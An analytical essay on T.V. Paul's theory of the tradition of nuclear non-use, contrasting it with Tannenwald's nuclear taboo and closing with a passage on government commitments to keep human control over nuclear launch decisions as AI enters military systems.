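# T.V. Paul's tradition of nuclear non-use and restraint on military AI

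## T.V. Paul's explanation of nuclear non-use

The tradition of non-use is the practice among nuclear-armed states, unbroken since August 1945, of not using nuclear weapons in war. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, popularized the phrase in the 1960s. T.V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, built a theory on it in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). Paul claims that states have come to treat the practice as an obligation, though one they may still break, without any treaty binding the nuclear-armed states to it. Governments are now arguing over limits on artificial intelligence in weapons and in nuclear command, so an account of how unwritten restraint forms has some use beyond nuclear history.

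The usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war is mutual deterrence, in which governments do not strike first because they expect a nuclear strike in reply. Paul accepts that this may largely explain relations between nuclear powers, but it does not explain their restraint toward non-nuclear states, which cannot retaliate in kind. Nuclear powers have fought several of these states, and sometimes lost, without using nuclear weapons. Some non-nuclear states even started wars against nuclear powers, expecting them not to use nuclear weapons. The early record gave little reason to expect such restraint. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* points out that the United States dropped both bombs within a month of the first nuclear test, and that the next 840 months passed without another nuclear attack.

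Fear of retaliation is enough to explain restraint between nuclear powers, so only restraint toward non-nuclear states counts as evidence for the tradition. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is therefore weak evidence either way, however close the superpowers came to war. "Use" here means an attack, so a state that tests nuclear weapons, deploys them or threatens someone with them has not broken the tradition. In a later article, *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), Paul describes the tradition as a partial restraint on using the weapons for anything beyond "existential deterrence", which roughly means keeping them as insurance against threats to the state's survival.

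### Two ways of choosing

In political science, a norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct. An informal norm is one that no treaty lays down and no court enforces. To explain why states might keep to one, Paul borrows a distinction from the scholars James March and Johan Olsen. Actors who follow the logic of consequences weigh expected gains and losses, while those who follow the logic of appropriateness ask what an actor of their kind ought to do. For example, a shopkeeper may give correct change because cheated customers don't come back, or because that is how an honest shopkeeper behaves. An onlooker can't tell which from the act alone, and historians of nuclear decisions have a similar problem.

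Research on non-use has mostly split into two camps. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, describe a rationalist camp that explains restraint by military utility and fear of retaliation, and a normative camp that explains it by moral constraint. The best-known normative theory is Nina Tannenwald's nuclear taboo, a shared prohibition that makes first use seem illegitimate whatever its military value. Goddard and Larkin think the split has done the research some harm, because each camp contains several mechanisms with different predictions.

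Paul had already declined to join either camp. *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* calls its approach "analytical eclecticism" and aims for an intermediate theory of one puzzle rather than a general theory of world politics. It still ranks the causes of non-use, putting concern for reputation, which belongs to the logic of consequences, first. The logic of appropriateness has increasingly mixed with it over the nuclear age.

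### From the weapon's effects to an informal norm

The causal chain starts with the physical destructiveness of nuclear weapons. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what a single bomb does to a city, and in Paul's account the hydrogen bomb tests of the early 1950s demonstrated this destructiveness more powerfully. The American test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 released about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone.

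Paul's explanation depends on how people perceive nuclear weapons as well as on their physical effects. He concedes that a prolonged conventional war can cause casualties on a somewhat similar scale, but people see nuclear weapons as different because their destruction is sudden and widespread and radiation lingers afterwards. Schelling emphasized the belief that nuclear weapons are unique and that once they are introduced into a war, nobody can keep their use limited.

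These effects create reputational costs for any state that uses the weapon, and Paul distinguishes three:

- The user would project a poor image. Other governments and their publics would see a state willing to do something monstrous, and would be slower to support it.
- Use would send a wrong signal about intentions. A state that fought for a limited aim with a nuclear weapon would look as if it had unlimited ones.
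- Use would set a bad precedent, since other nuclear states could point to it when their own turn came.

Writers on deterrence normally use "reputation" to mean credibility, a name for carrying out one's threats. The reviewer Aaron Karp, whom Paul quotes on the *Reviews* page of a personal website, observes that Paul is more concerned with esteem. Concern for esteem gives a government a reason not to fire a weapon it has threatened to fire, even when concern for credibility gives it a reason to do so.

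Fear of precedent is the closest of the three to ordinary deterrence. Goddard and Larkin place it on the rationalist side, because a state that sets a precedent for nuclear use may face such use itself in a later crisis. A leader could have this fear without caring about others' opinions.

Faced with these consequences, states practise self-deterrence, holding back because of the harm their own act would do them, even without a threat of retaliation in kind. Michaels (2024), in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, traces the term to the late 1970s and early 1980s, before Paul's theory, when it usually meant American or NATO unwillingness to use nuclear weapons, for example on West German soil. The political scientist Robert Jervis then applied it to states that frighten themselves with imagined dangers, as Britain did when it exaggerated German air power in the 1930s. Richard Ned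 Lebow widened it to include the domestic political, moral and psychological consequences of a policy. Paul defines it more narrowly than Lebow, as "self-imposed reputational concerns arising from moral, legal, and other normative considerations".

The last step in Paul's explanation is repetition. The first governments to abstain had no practice to follow, but later governments know of the earlier abstentions and abstain partly to keep the practice going. Paul describes two ways this happens. First, the drawbacks of use become entrenched, presumably because a state that ends decades of non-use will attract more blame than one that fires a weapon others fire regularly. Second, ideas about how a responsible state behaves develop around the practice, and the habit becomes an informal norm once governments begin to treat appropriateness as a reason in itself.

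This link is probably the hardest to verify. One government may abstain out of respect for the norm and another because nuclear use would still badly damage its reputation. Both would leave much the same record, unless someone wrote an unusually candid account of the meeting. Paul's claim is correspondingly modest. *Taboo or tradition?* gives the tradition "partial credit" for the absence of nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states.

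### Reputation arbiters and the place of morality

An act damages a state's reputation only if others judge it. Paul's reputation arbiters are scientists, strategists, peace movements and governments, especially those of developing countries. They have no authority over nuclear powers, but on Paul's account their arguments made nuclear use more damaging to a state's reputation. They argued in both logics: nuclear use would have terrible results, and a responsible state does not do such things. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to nuclear testing about a month after the Bikini explosion. Washington and Moscow were then competing for the goodwill of newly independent states, so the opinion of a leader like Nehru carried some weight with both.

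Paul's explanation of non-use relies on moral beliefs as well as self-interest, so it differs from Tannenwald's by more than a simple contrast between self-interest and morality. George Quester's review of the book leans toward that simpler contrast, emphasizing practical considerations of national interest. In Paul's text, moral, ethical and legal factors matter to the extent that they enter into reputational considerations. Leaders with no scruples about bombing a city would still expect damage to their reputation if arbiters such as allies, voters and neutral governments had scruples. Without those moral beliefs, most of the damage would disappear. The theory therefore assumes that somebody holds these beliefs, but not necessarily the person making the decision. The norm that grows out of repeated non-use then gives moral ideas a more direct influence on the decision.

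Restraint also served the nuclear powers' interests. Paul calls non-use a partially "invented tradition", meaning one that is deliberately created, and cites the historian Eric Hobsbawm on the idea. During the Cold War, the United States wanted to keep the peace through mutual deterrence and to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb. A reputation for non-use helped with both, and the Soviet Union had similar aims. If either superpower had used nuclear weapons on a country without them, every other non-nuclear country would have had a strong reason to build its own. Abstaining also made the major powers' monopoly look more legitimate.

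Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, makes a similar point about incentives without relying on a norm, arguing that nuclear use may push hostile states to build nuclear weapons and damage the user's long-term security. A sceptic could go further and attribute much of the restraint to non-proliferation policy alone. Paul would have to base his reply on the later decades, when governments had inherited a practice of non-use and also had an interest in preventing proliferation.

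Non-nuclear states seem to have believed in the restraint up to a point. Irving Lewis (2010), reviewing the book for *Études internationales*, summarizes Paul's evidence that countries technologically able to build a bomb instead joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because they trusted nuclear powers not to attack them unless vital interests were at stake. Yet they kept asking for legally binding guarantees. All the nuclear powers except China refused, because ambiguity about when they might use the weapons helped deter attacks of any kind.

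### The record, and the contrast with chemical weapons

The evidence for the theory is a series of wars in which a nuclear power suffered heavy losses against a non-nuclear opponent but did not use its nuclear weapons. The United States withdrew its forces from Vietnam in 1973 after losing about 58,000 people, and its South Vietnamese ally collapsed two years later. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan in 1989 after failing to defeat the resistance in nine years of war. China invaded Vietnam in February 1979, took heavy casualties and withdrew within about a month.

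Some of these cases are stronger evidence for a tradition of non-use than others. Goddard and Larkin note that a nuclear power attacking a non-nuclear state must still consider whether that state's nuclear-armed patron might retaliate in kind. North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese backing, and by 1979 Vietnam had a new friendship treaty with Moscow, so deterrence may have played some part in both wars. Deterrence seems a weaker explanation in Afghanistan, where the guerrillas had American weapons but no American nuclear guarantee, although fighters scattered across mountains are also a poor nuclear target.

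Paul answers that last worry by pointing out that tactical obstacles depend on the particular war, while nuclear powers have abstained in jungles, mountains and deserts, against both armies and guerrillas. He concludes that something more general must be at work alongside tactics. This is a reasonable argument against any single tactical explanation, but it is weaker against the possibility that different obstacles mattered in different wars. It also does not address Costlow's equally general alternative, that nuclear strikes exceed what a state needs to achieve its political objectives at an acceptable cost. That reasoning would apply in both Vietnam and Afghanistan. It overlaps with Paul's theory if "acceptable cost" includes damage to reputation, but competes with it if the cost is purely military.

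The behaviour of non-nuclear states is a separate kind of evidence. Paul observes that they sometimes count on restraint, and Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982 fits that observation. Quester considers it one of the book's more interesting cases. But Britain's official history of the war concludes that the government never seriously considered using nuclear weapons. Argentina may have relied on a norm, or may only have judged that nobody would start a nuclear war over islands with fewer than two thousand inhabitants. If Britain was never tempted to use nuclear weapons, the case is weak evidence for a tradition of resisting that temptation.

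States have broken the norms against chemical and biological weapons more widely than the tradition of nuclear non-use, although the law against those weapons is firmer. Paul points out that most nuclear states have made legal commitments against chemical and biological weapons and tend to deny that they would use them even to deter or retaliate. The same states openly reserve the right to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Yet armies used gas in the First World War despite the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s although it had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of such weapons in war.

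So a legal ban is neither necessary for long restraint nor enough to produce it. Paul's mechanism offers one explanation for the difference between nuclear weapons and poison gas: people dread nuclear weapons more, so using them would damage a state's reputation more. Opportunity must also explain part of the difference, because far fewer governments have ever had a nuclear weapon to use, while even a poor or desperate state can make poison gas.

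Chemical weapons also provide one of the better examples of self-deterrence, from before the nuclear age. Michaels asks why Germany did not use gas on the battlefield against Poland in 1939, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1940, or Greece and Yugoslavia in 1941. None of these countries was likely to retaliate with gas, and Britain did not threaten to retaliate on an ally's behalf until May 1942, when Winston Churchill did so to protect the Soviet Union. Michaels considers three explanations: gas offered no military advantage, Hitler and the generals had bad memories of it from the First World War, or they feared alienating international opinion and starting an exchange they could not control. He considers the third at least as plausible as the others, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

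Governments that feared the political consequences of using gas, and later atomic bombs, also set up special controls so that only the highest authorities, not field commanders, could order their use. These controls allow self-deterrence to work, because the people who decide will have to answer to allies and voters.

### What reviewers objected to

The review extracts that Paul reproduces on *Reviews* are mostly favourable. Lawrence Freedman, the historian of nuclear strategy, called the basic analysis well judged but allowed that some of the interpretations might be open to question. David James Gill found the central argument largely convincing but thought the extent of the tradition's influence debatable. Gill's reservation is more serious, because "partial credit" can mean a great deal or very little, and the theory offers no way to measure it.

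Lewis found the coverage overambitious. The book has two historical chapters on the United States and another on its recent policy, while Russia, Britain, France and China share one chapter, and Israel, India and Pakistan share another. North Korea is absent. The imbalance matters because the theory is about nuclear states in general, but the fullest evidence comes from a democracy with open archives and vocal domestic critics, where one would expect reputation to have the most influence. Lewis also stressed that the norm is only informal, and expected doubts about its strength to persist until states turn it into enforceable law.

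Michaels later argued that Paul and others define self-deterrence too narrowly by tying it to reputation, since leaders also talk themselves out of military action for fear of quagmires, long occupations or intervention by third parties. In the 1960s, for example, American planners limited their plans for invading North Vietnam because they expected China to intervene, based on the Korean War rather than any formal Chinese threat. If such fears restrained the ground war, they may also have restrained nuclear planning, and a researcher who looks only for concerns about reputation will miss them.

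### Five conditions for a tradition of restraint

Similar restraint might form around another weapon or technology under the five conditions below. They are inferred from Paul's mechanism, and the list and wording are not his.

1. People know the effects of the act and dread them. Hiroshima and the hydrogen bomb tests did this for nuclear weapons, and a danger that stays theoretical would probably do it less well.
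2. Outsiders can tell that the act has taken place and who committed it. Nobody can hide a nuclear attack on a city. A state that can act in secret, or plausibly deny what it did, has much less reputation at risk.
3. The actor cares about the opinion of an audience that would condemn the act. The audience needs some hold over the actor, such as votes, alliances or cooperation on a treaty.
4. Actors have abstained when they had something to gain from acting. Vietnam counts for more than the Falklands here, and a state that holds back only because the technology doesn't work yet has not abstained in this sense at all.
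5. Those who abstain benefit from doing so. The superpowers got help in slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, which gave them a reason to keep up the practice even in years when few people were watching.

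## Whether nuclear non-use is a tradition or a taboo

The main rival to Paul's explanation is Nina Tannenwald's nuclear taboo. Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, developed the idea in a 1999 article about American decisions in four wars, a 2005 article about the norm's origins, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, and a 2007 book, *The Nuclear Taboo*. The 2005 article defines the taboo as the belief that first use is wrong, rather than the record of non-use, because luck or deterrence could also have produced that record. In a 2018 article summarized by the Watson Institute, Tannenwald calls the record a "tradition of non-use" and keeps "taboo" for the inhibition. Paul uses "tradition" for both the record and the sense of obligation.

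Tannenwald has several reasons for using a word as strong as "taboo". The prohibition concerns something dangerous, and people expect awful consequences if anyone breaks it. It also draws a bright line, so using a small nuclear weapon on a remote battlefield violates it just as using a large one on a city does. And people experience it as a taboo. Political and military leaders began using the word in the early 1950s, when hardly any tradition of non-use existed. Tannenwald's 2007 book, as Goddard and Larkin quote it, describes a norm with "absoluteness, unthinkingness, and taken-for-grantedness".

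Tannenwald traces the taboo to four processes. Anti-nuclear movements pressured governments, and the Soviet Union campaigned for a ban partly to discredit American weapons. Some leaders held back out of conscience or because they doubted the weapons' military value. Finally, repeated non-use became a convention that people came to feel obliged to keep. Paul could accept this last process with little change. The two differ more on who wanted the norm. Tannenwald stresses that Washington resisted it for much of the 1950s, while Paul puts more weight on what the superpowers gained from it.

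Goddard and Larkin describe two ways the taboo can restrain a leader. Some leaders internalize the taboo and find nuclear use unthinkable. Others do not, but they expect their publics to reject nuclear use as immoral. A leader who fears only the public's reaction is hard to tell apart from the leader in Paul's theory, who fears for the country's reputation.

### Paul's case against the word "taboo"

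Paul answered the 2007 book in *Taboo or tradition?*, arguing that a taboo by its nature forbids people to discuss breaking it. Yet nuclear states have military strategies that call for nuclear use in some circumstances, and they have considered it in many crises. Paul concluded that their restraint must be weaker than a taboo and that they can alter it if circumstances compel them to. He saw signs of this by 2010, when the United States, Russia, Britain and France had expanded their conditions for use to include pre-emption and action against "rogue" states and terrorists.

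There is little doubt about the facts of nuclear planning. In December 1954, NATO officially adopted the first use of tactical nuclear weapons as a response to a Soviet conventional attack. Goddard and Larkin also cite the scholar Lynn Eden's finding that debates about nuclear use ran through American strategy in Korea and Vietnam, and arose to some extent in the 1991 Gulf War.

The premise about taboos is easier to attack. Most societies treat cannibalism as taboo, yet starving castaways have discussed it and sometimes done it, and no one concluded that the taboo didn't exist. Among scholars of the nuclear norm, Harald Müller holds that a taboo allows no exceptions. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reply that people accept killing in self-defence despite a taboo on killing, and that a state that fears for its survival might claim a similar exception.

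Tannenwald had conceded part of Paul's point in 2005, accepting that the nuclear norm has many but not all of the features of a taboo. No law bans use outright, and states may own the weapons and openly prepare to use them, whereas the Hindu taboo on beef rules out even preparing to eat it. Tannenwald does not seem to have answered Paul's 2010 article directly. But in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2010), an interview published in SGI Quarterly that October, Tannenwald described the taboo as reflecting both morality and self-interest, which makes the two scholars' views more similar than their terms suggest.

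Paul also proposes three tests of a full prohibition, which are more useful than the argument over a word because one can check them against events:

- Nuclear states do not use the weapons against non-nuclear states. They have passed this test since August 1945.
- They do not make loose threats. They have failed this one. In December 1954, during a crisis with China, which had no bomb yet, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said publicly that US policy would gradually include atomic weapons as conventional weapons for tactical purposes.
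- They do not introduce the weapons into the theatre of war. They have failed this one too: British warships carried nuclear depth charges south during the Falklands War of 1982.

This record supports Paul's claim that the restraint is partial. Tannenwald's defenders can answer that only the test about use was ever relevant. World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* reports the political scientist Lauren Sukin's argument that a taboo on use does not cover threats. Paul does not count threats as breaches of the tradition either. They are still evidence of how deep the norm goes, since a government that found nuclear use unthinkable would have trouble threatening it or making the threat believable.

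The legal prohibition is similarly incomplete. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found the use or threat of nuclear weapons "generally" unlawful, but it could not say definitively whether this held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Tannenwald places the opinion within a trend of shrinking legitimacy for nuclear weapons, alongside nuclear-free zones and promises not to attack non-nuclear states. It also fits Paul's account, because the court left open the case in which a state would be most tempted to use nuclear weapons. The opinion is weak evidence about moral belief, though, because people can find an act abhorrent before lawyers agree on whether it is illegal.

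### Korea as a test case

In the Korean War of 1950–53, American forces fought North Korea and China, neither of which had nuclear weapons. On 30 November 1950, President Harry Truman told reporters that the atomic bomb was under active consideration and that field commanders would decide whether to use it. According to Pauly's *Containing the Atom* (2010), the statement was untrue but caused immediate alarm, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to plead against nuclear use.

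Tannenwald's evidence suggests that conscience restrained Truman. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to further atomic attacks and told the cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. During the Korean War, he again recoiled from the idea of using atomic weapons. This looks like moral conviction, but not necessarily a taboo, because a taboo is a shared belief. By Tannenwald's own account, the bomb carried no particular stigma in 1945, and the taboo was only starting to emerge in the 1950s.

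Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, had fewer scruples about using atomic weapons. Many in his administration thought they could halt a Chinese counteroffensive, but Tannenwald argues that Eisenhower held back because he worried about public reactions at home and abroad. In October 1953, about ten weeks after the armistice, Dulles told the National Security Council that "we must manage to remove the taboo from the use of these weapons".

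Tannenwald takes the remark as evidence that a norm was already restricting one of the most powerful officials in the world, who called it a taboo and resented it. Paul sees an official discussing how to get rid of the restriction, and a real taboo should prevent that discussion. Tannenwald agrees that Eisenhower and Dulles did not personally share the taboo. That same month, their administration approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions, and for several years it tried to persuade the public that small nuclear weapons were ordinary weapons.

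The campaign failed. In May 1957, Dulles warned that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local conflict, the world would see it as a ruthless military power, as it had seen Germany. This closely matches the poor image that Paul lists among the reputational costs. Yet Dulles expected others to judge the United States morally, and mentioned that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, thought such weapons wrong on religious grounds. So under Eisenhower, it was mostly others who held the moral belief, while the leaders calculated its effects. Both theories allow for this combination, but neither can fully explain the restraint, because Tannenwald also names deterrence, scarcity of bombs and lack of readiness as possible reasons for early non-use.

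Part of the dispute is about how to classify a leader's fear of reputational damage. Goddard and Larkin count it as a normative cause, because public revulsion produces the damage. Paul counts it under the logic of consequences. The minutes of one meeting can therefore support either theory.

Better evidence would come from cases where conviction and concern for reputation would lead to different decisions. A leader who refused a nuclear strike that the public wanted, or one that nobody could trace, would be showing conviction. A leader whose objections disappeared once opinion became more accepting of nuclear use would probably have been worried about reputation. Archives are of limited help because officials who find an option unthinkable may never write it down, so the surviving documents probably overstate the role of calculation.

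### What survey experiments found

Researchers can test whether people treat nuclear non-use as a taboo by giving them fictional crises and varying the details. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that if a belief is a taboo, changing the advantages and drawbacks should not easily shift it.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda and varied how much better a nuclear weapon would work than a conventional one. They found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, with few features of a taboo. People's choices depended mostly on military usefulness.

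*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated the American dilemma of 1945 in a survey. According to Stanford News (2017), a representative sample of Americans read in July 2015 about a war that began when Iran attacked a US warship. The president could send troops to march on Tehran or use nuclear weapons. The Harvard Crimson (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that 60% preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to a ground attack that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. When the civilian toll was two million, almost 60% still approved. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that public opinion was unlikely to seriously constrain a president.

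Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino studied the American, British, French and Israeli publics in a 2022 paper. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, describe the study's fictional news story, in which terrorists in Libya are preparing a chemical attack on the respondents' capital that could kill 3,000 people. A conventional strike has a 45% chance of destroying the target and a nuclear strike 90%, and either would kill 2,700 people. French respondents were as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons, and Israelis were at least as willing. Goddard and Larkin add that across these studies people preferred conventional weapons when all else was equal, and that support for nuclear use fell as civilian deaths rose, though the Iran figures show little such decline.

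The results seem to damage Tannenwald's theory more than Paul's, since a tradition based on weighing harms against benefits should weaken as the benefits grow. But Paul's theory also depends on an audience that would condemn the user. An article in Lawfare describes experiments in the United States and India that randomly varied which country launched a hypothetical nuclear attack. Support was no lower when an ally or partner attacked than when the respondents' own government did. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use by foreign countries. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so these are the cases in which Paul expects reputation to matter most. If the answers are a good guide to real reactions, a government that launched a nuclear attack might lose less goodwill among friendly publics than Paul's theory suggests.

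Carpenter and Montgomery challenged the sceptical findings in 2020 by rerunning one of the experiments with additions that tested people's knowledge of international law and the power of moral arguments. They concluded that norms against targeting civilians significantly constrain American opinion. This is evidence of a norm protecting civilians, which is not quite the same as a taboo on nuclear weapons. A Russian survey by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco separates the two better, because respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area.

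CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that Sagan and Valentino's later research found attitudes can shift with the arguments people encounter in the press. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which uses variations of the Iran scenario, also finds that attitudes depend heavily on context and the individual. Simpler polls show far more opposition to nuclear use. In a January 2025 survey of 802 Italians by Battistelli and Farruggia, 81% called nuclear weapons fundamentally different and their use always wrong, while 10% thought use appropriate in some cases. They suggest that people give detached opinions in ordinary polls but respond under emotional pressure in experiments. That seems plausible, and if so, the experiments more closely resemble a crisis, when restraint matters most.

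Even a good experiment is only indirect evidence about leaders. A president must deal with advisers, lawyers and allies and live with the result, while a respondent only reads an invented news story. Sagan and Valentino think the experiments may understate support for nuclear use, because respondents feel less emotion than people do in a real war. But responsibility for the decision could make leaders less willing to use nuclear weapons than respondents are. Public opinion matters most directly when leaders hold back for fear of it, but they then act on their own estimate of it, which may be wrong and may include opinion abroad. In 1958, for instance, Eisenhower estimated that half of American opinion and as much as two-thirds of the world opposed the administration's nuclear policy. Cold War wargames come somewhat closer to real decisions, and Pauly found that the elites who took part in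 them worried about getting a reputation as warmongers.

### Precision weapons and the mechanisms behind restraint

Goddard and Larkin count at least five mechanisms for nuclear non-use within the rationalist and normative camps, and newer weapons could weaken some of them but not others. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, carries a 300-kiloton warhead and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The B61-12 bomb can be set to a yield as low as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. In one estimate they cite, a Minuteman strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people, and precision weapons might reduce that to as few as 700. They caution that any nuclear weapon would still cause enormous harm in a city, and that fire and radiation are unpredictable.

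On the rationalist side, if the harm of nuclear war restrains leaders, less destructive weapons make use more likely. If restraint depends on credible threats, smaller weapons may make use less likely, because an enemy will more readily believe that a government would fire them. On the normative side, a taboo on all nuclear weapons should hold regardless of their size, but a norm that protects civilians could restrain planners less, or not at all, once they expect few civilian deaths.

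The fifth mechanism is contestation, in which people argue about what a norm means and which norm applies. Disarmament campaigners condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, and advocates of precision weapons can reply that theirs are not. An argument meant to strengthen the taboo may then help legitimize a new class of weapon. Goddard and Larkin see contestation as similar to Paul's tradition because both treat restraint as a convention that people can revise. Paul's model probably also draws on the cost mechanism, but there the damage is to reputation, and it could stay high for a small bomb if people still saw its use as the end of eight decades of non-use.

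### Russian threats and recent opinion

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the norm more severely than most Cold War crises had. Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats by December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, considers most of them frightening allusions or symbolic gestures. The exception is late September and early October 2022, when evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for possible use of smaller nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian advances. After a harsh international reaction, Vladimir Putin claimed in October that Russia had only hinted at nuclear use in response to Western statements.

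The retreat fits Paul's account, since restraint followed foreign condemnation. But deterrence may also explain it, because Ukraine, though it had no nuclear weapons, had nuclear-armed friends, and Western governments also warned of reprisals. By June 2026, according to ICDS's *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), Western fear of Russian threats seemed to have diminished, and governments had expanded military aid despite them. The threats' loss of effect is weak evidence of how strong a norm against use is.

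Carpenter is more optimistic. *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (2025), a Foreign Policy article, discusses the norm in the context of weakening treaties and nuclear brinkmanship. A blog post, *The Nuclear Taboo*, quotes the article's polling, which found that 83% of Americans consider nuclear use a violation of international law, a share that has been steady since 2017. American troops and veterans take a similar view of nuclear attacks on populated areas. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the share of troops and veterans who would limit nuclear use to "extreme and limited circumstances" rose from 48% to 61%, while 21% said the weapons should never be used.

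These figures show a strong presumption against use, but most of the military respondents accepted an exception, much as the World Court left room for one. The law may also restrain people less than the 83% suggests. If that figure and the 60% approval in the Iran experiment both hold for the American public, at least four in ten Americans think nuclear use is illegal but would approve of it in some scenario.

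Tannenwald said in a January 2026 interview with Gulan that the taboo remained widely held but nuclear restraint was eroding. Governments still treated use as a last resort, even as they built up arsenals and took more risks. Tannenwald thought the renewed emphasis on tactical weapons, which some people see as more usable, challenged the taboo most. Tannenwald also said that conviction and strategic calculation can both uphold a norm. Paul would presumably agree, and the remaining disagreement is over how much each contributes.

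### What each model predicts

The tradition and taboo models differ most clearly in what they predict when the forbidden act changes. Goddard and Larkin state what the taboo model predicts for less harmful weapons. The rest of the comparison is inferred from Paul's and Tannenwald's accounts.

| Change in the act | If restraint is a tradition | If restraint is an internalized taboo |
|---|---|---|
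| It becomes more useful | Restraint weakens as the expected gain approaches the cost to reputation | Restraint changes little, because leaders do not treat the act as an option |
| It becomes less harmful | Restraint weakens if others condemn the act less, though breaking a long practice still has a cost | Restraint holds as long as people still place the act in the forbidden category |
| It becomes easier to hide | Restraint weakens sharply, because outsiders cannot punish what they do not see | Restraint holds, because the leader would still think the act wrong |

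The taboo column applies only to leaders who themselves believe that using nuclear weapons is wrong. Leaders who only fear a public that believes this should behave much as the tradition column predicts, so a drop in restraint would not prove that the public held no taboo. Secrecy should be the best test of whether leaders are restrained by conviction or by concern for their reputation, because their moral objection would remain even if nobody could find out what they did. Nuclear history offers no such test, since a government could not hide a nuclear attack and could at most hope to hide who launched it.

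## Human control of nuclear launch and limits on superhuman AI

Most nuclear-armed governments now say that people, not an AI system, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Both ideas would rule out an act that nobody is known to have committed, whereas the tradition of nuclear non-use began after Hiroshima. No published work seems to apply Paul's theory to either in detail, so the comparisons here are inferred from the five conditions set out earlier: dread of the act, visibility, an audience that matters, something to gain by acting, and some benefit from abstaining.

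### What governments have promised about launch

The United States, Britain and France made the earliest promise in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, undertaking to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, points out that the promise does not mention AI. Shanahan adds that a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained almost the same sentence. The published version does not refer to nuclear weapons.

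On 16 November 2024, in a statement concerning AI, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their wording covers the decision itself but not the work of informing it, which plausibly includes warning, intelligence and planning. The next month Congress passed its own version, section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The section sets no penalty and protects the execution of an order more clearly than the judgement behind it.

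The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025). It demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the United States and Russia had voted no in committee, where the count was 115 to 8. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained.

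The resolution covers far more than launch, so a state could vote against it without supporting machine launch. The American delegation explained its vote against a companion resolution on military AI by objecting to a "global governance regime", and Klare interprets the nuclear vote the same way. The nuclear powers seem willing to make a narrow promise that they word themselves, but not to accept a broad one written by others. They responded in much the same way when non-nuclear states asked for binding guarantees against attack. This is compatible with Paul's theory, since the tradition of non-use never rested on a treaty. The 118 votes in favor also suggest that the promise has an audience, including many of the developing countries that Paul counts among the reputation arbiters.

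By mid-2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) takes this count from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* and lists the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. The seven states' statements probably vary a good deal. Russia is on the list, but it voted against the resolution in committee and took no part in the joint statements of 2022 and 2024.

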